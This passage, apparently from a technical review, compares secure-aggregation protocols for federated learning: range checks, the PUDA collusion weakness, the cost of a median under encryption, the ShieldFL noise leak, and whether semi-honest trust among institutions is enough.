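Their first two protocols check ranges with oblivious transfer, a technique that lets a client fetch one of two messages without revealing which one it chose. The client makes one choice for each bit of each parameter and obtains a usable result only if every parameter is within its limit. The server learns nothing else about the values. For 16,384,000 parameters of 20 bits, this takes about 328 million transfers per client in each round. Even with fast methods for producing transfers in bulk, this is far more work than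 encrypting the update. The method is secure only if the server is semi-honest, so the third protocol uses zero-knowledge range proofs instead.

Karakoç and colleagues base their check of the sum on PUDA, an earlier protocol in which each client attaches a tag to its ciphertext. Multiplying the tags gives a tag for the sum, and a verifier can use that tag and a public key to check the sum. All the clients hold a secret value, g^a, that the aggregator must not know. If one client leaks it, the aggregator can add x to the sum and multiply the combined tag by g^(a·x), and the false sum will pass the check. PUDA therefore does not protect the sum when the aggregator colludes with a client, which is the kind of coalition these encryption protocols are meant to withstand. It also requires a trusted dealer to hand out the keys.

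### Why the median is harder than the average

The aggregation rule can resist poisoning. For example, the median of 3, 5 and 292 is 5, so one extreme value has little effect. Other robust rules discard the highest and lowest values or, like multi-Krum, select the updates closest to the rest.

These rules have to compare updates with one another. In lattice encryption, adding two encrypted numbers takes one fast step, but comparing them takes many multiplications in sequence, which requires a longer modulus and the multiplication keys that an averaging protocol leaves out. Finding the median of 32 updates by comparing every pair takes 496 comparisons per parameter. If each update has 2,000 ciphertexts, that is 992,000 ciphertext comparisons, each made up of many operations, while averaging takes 62,000 additions.

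Threshold keys, unlike individual keys, make it possible to compute the median and similar rules under encryption. In 2024, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues pointed to work by Choffrut and others on such computations, which a threshold scheme could reuse. The median leaks information differently from the average, because with an odd number of clients the result for each parameter is one client's exact value, although it does not reveal whose.

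Many systems avoid the heavy computation by having two servers compare protected updates together. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that one such system, ShieldFL, exposes the updates during the comparison because it hides all the gradients with the same random noise. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 4 and the noise is 50, the hidden values are 53, 55 and 54. Client 1 knows its own input, so it can subtract 3 from 53 to get the noise and then work out the other inputs. The repaired scheme still assumes that the two servers do not collude.

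*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system that detects network intrusions at oilfield sites, shows how much the privacy of updates depends on this assumption. An attacker with unencrypted updates could place a site's most common type of attack among its top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker did no better than chance with one server's data, but did as well with both servers' data as with unencrypted updates. The system also reveals whether each update passed the check for poisoning. This bit leaked little in the tests, but a proof under a simulation-based definition would have to allow for it as an extra output.

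### Whether institutions can rely on semi-honest behaviour

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues justify the semi-honest model by citing the agreements hospitals can sign before training and the hospitals' shared interests. They also note that a single malicious client can corrupt an average even if every cryptographic step is correct, so stronger proofs would remove only part of the risk. The pharmaceutical companies reached a similar conclusion about inference attacks, and considered the remaining risks acceptable once legal controls supplemented secure aggregation. Signatures support such controls because a signed ciphertext or decryption share gives a wronged partner evidence.

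Contracts deter only deviations that somebody can detect, however, and they do not bind an intruder who takes over a partner's server. Pharmaceutical companies compete with one another, so they have more to gain from cheating than hospitals do. Even an honest hospital may spoil the average by recording a laboratory value in the wrong unit, and the encryption prevents the others from finding out which hospital made the error.

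A federation of known institutions can reasonably do without proofs for every ciphertext. It has less reason to skip comparing model hashes, signing messages, verifying the sum with random multipliers and limiting decryption requests, because these checks add almost no traffic and stop an aggregator that cheats without a client's help. Range proofs and zero-knowledge proofs become worthwhile when the members compete with one another or when the federation admits unknown members.
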